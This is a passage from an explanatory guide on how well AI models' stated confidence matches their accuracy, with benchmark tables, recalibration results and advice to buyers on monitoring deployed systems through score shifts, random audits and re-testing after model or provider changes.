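|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% |
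| Grok-4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

Four of the models were underconfident on average. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro had almost the same average stated confidence, but Gemini-3.1-Pro was wrong more than five times as often. These averages measure only mean calibration, and the 102 answers came from variants of just 34 questions.

Sánchez also gave models 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, first with only the relevant files and then with many irrelevant ones added. Accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. According to Sánchez, the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. If so, recalibration could make average confidence match accuracy but could not help an operator find the wrong answers.

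Some overconfident models are more informative. On the open conjectures in geometric analysis, Khaitan and colleagues measured a discrimination of 0.71 for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, despite its extreme overconfidence. Its ranking was useful, and recalibration could make its percentages more realistic, though nine solved problems are too few to fit a line precisely. In *ConfidenceBench*, two of the 15 models matched a human tester's Brier score of about 0.10, while five did worse than 0.1875, the baseline for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

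Language models' confidence scores can also be less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that a score combining agreement and stated confidence had an ECE of 0.176 on questions like those used in training and 0.305 on other questions. Additional training for calibration reduced these to 0.097 and 0.182, but a gap remained, and neither reduced figure would meet a limit of 0.05.

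### Monitoring when answers come late or never

Repeating the calculation on cases from actual use is the obvious way to check whether a test result still holds. This is easy for smoke alerts, since crews soon find out whether there was a fire. It is much harder for Allix5's five-year predictions, because the first patients' outcomes won't be complete before 2030.

While waiting for outcomes, the buyer can monitor the scores. In the smoke example, the share of pictures scored 0.9 falls from 50% in the test to 18% in use, and the buyer can see this without knowing which pictures contain smoke. If smoke still looks the same as it did in the test, the new prevalence π must satisfy 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.18, so π is 10%. The vendor can then correct the scores before any outcomes arrive.

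Steady scores are much less reassuring, since some networks stayed confident under cloud. Estimating current accuracy from average confidence assumes that the scores are still calibrated, which is what the monitor is supposed to check. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research that found such estimates get worse when inputs change. Tracking the inputs is therefore worthwhile too, for example the share of foggy pictures or the number of new cameras.

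The most reliable evidence comes from a random audit, in which reviewers establish the right answer for a sample of outputs each month. Suppose they audit 100 outputs with a score of 0.95 and raise an alarm if ten or more are wrong. If the scores are right, a false alarm will occur in about 3% of months. If the error rate has risen from 5% to 12%, the audit will detect the rise 77% of the time in the first month and about 95% of the time within two months.

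The sample used to recheck calibration has to include outputs that operators accepted without checking. Operators usually check the outputs they doubt, so the outcomes recorded in normal use come mostly from those. A medical score can also look too high because it led a doctor to prescribe a drug that prevented the disease.

Sometimes nobody will ever know the right answer, such as whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. Reviewers can then only judge whether the output was reasonable given the available evidence. This measures agreement with the reviewers and may miss errors they share with the system. A buyer can also run the system on stored cases with known answers to detect changes in the software, but this won't detect changes in the world since those cases were collected.

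Some changes should trigger a new test without waiting for an alarm. The table lists the most common ones and what each requires.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model, further training or a rewritten prompt | Repeat the full test on new cases |
| New recalibration | Repeat the full test on cases not used to fit it |
| New site, camera or type of user | Test cases from the new conditions |
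| New definition of a correct output | Relabel the old cases and recalculate |
| Security or speed fix | Rerun the old cases, and repeat the full test if any displayed score changes |

The check in the last row takes the least effort, and it also protects buyers who use a language model on a provider's servers, since the provider may update the model without notice. The contract can require the provider to keep a fixed version available and announce changes. A buyer without such a clause can run the same few hundred stored cases every week and compare the scores with the previous week's. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the buyer first needs to measure how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.
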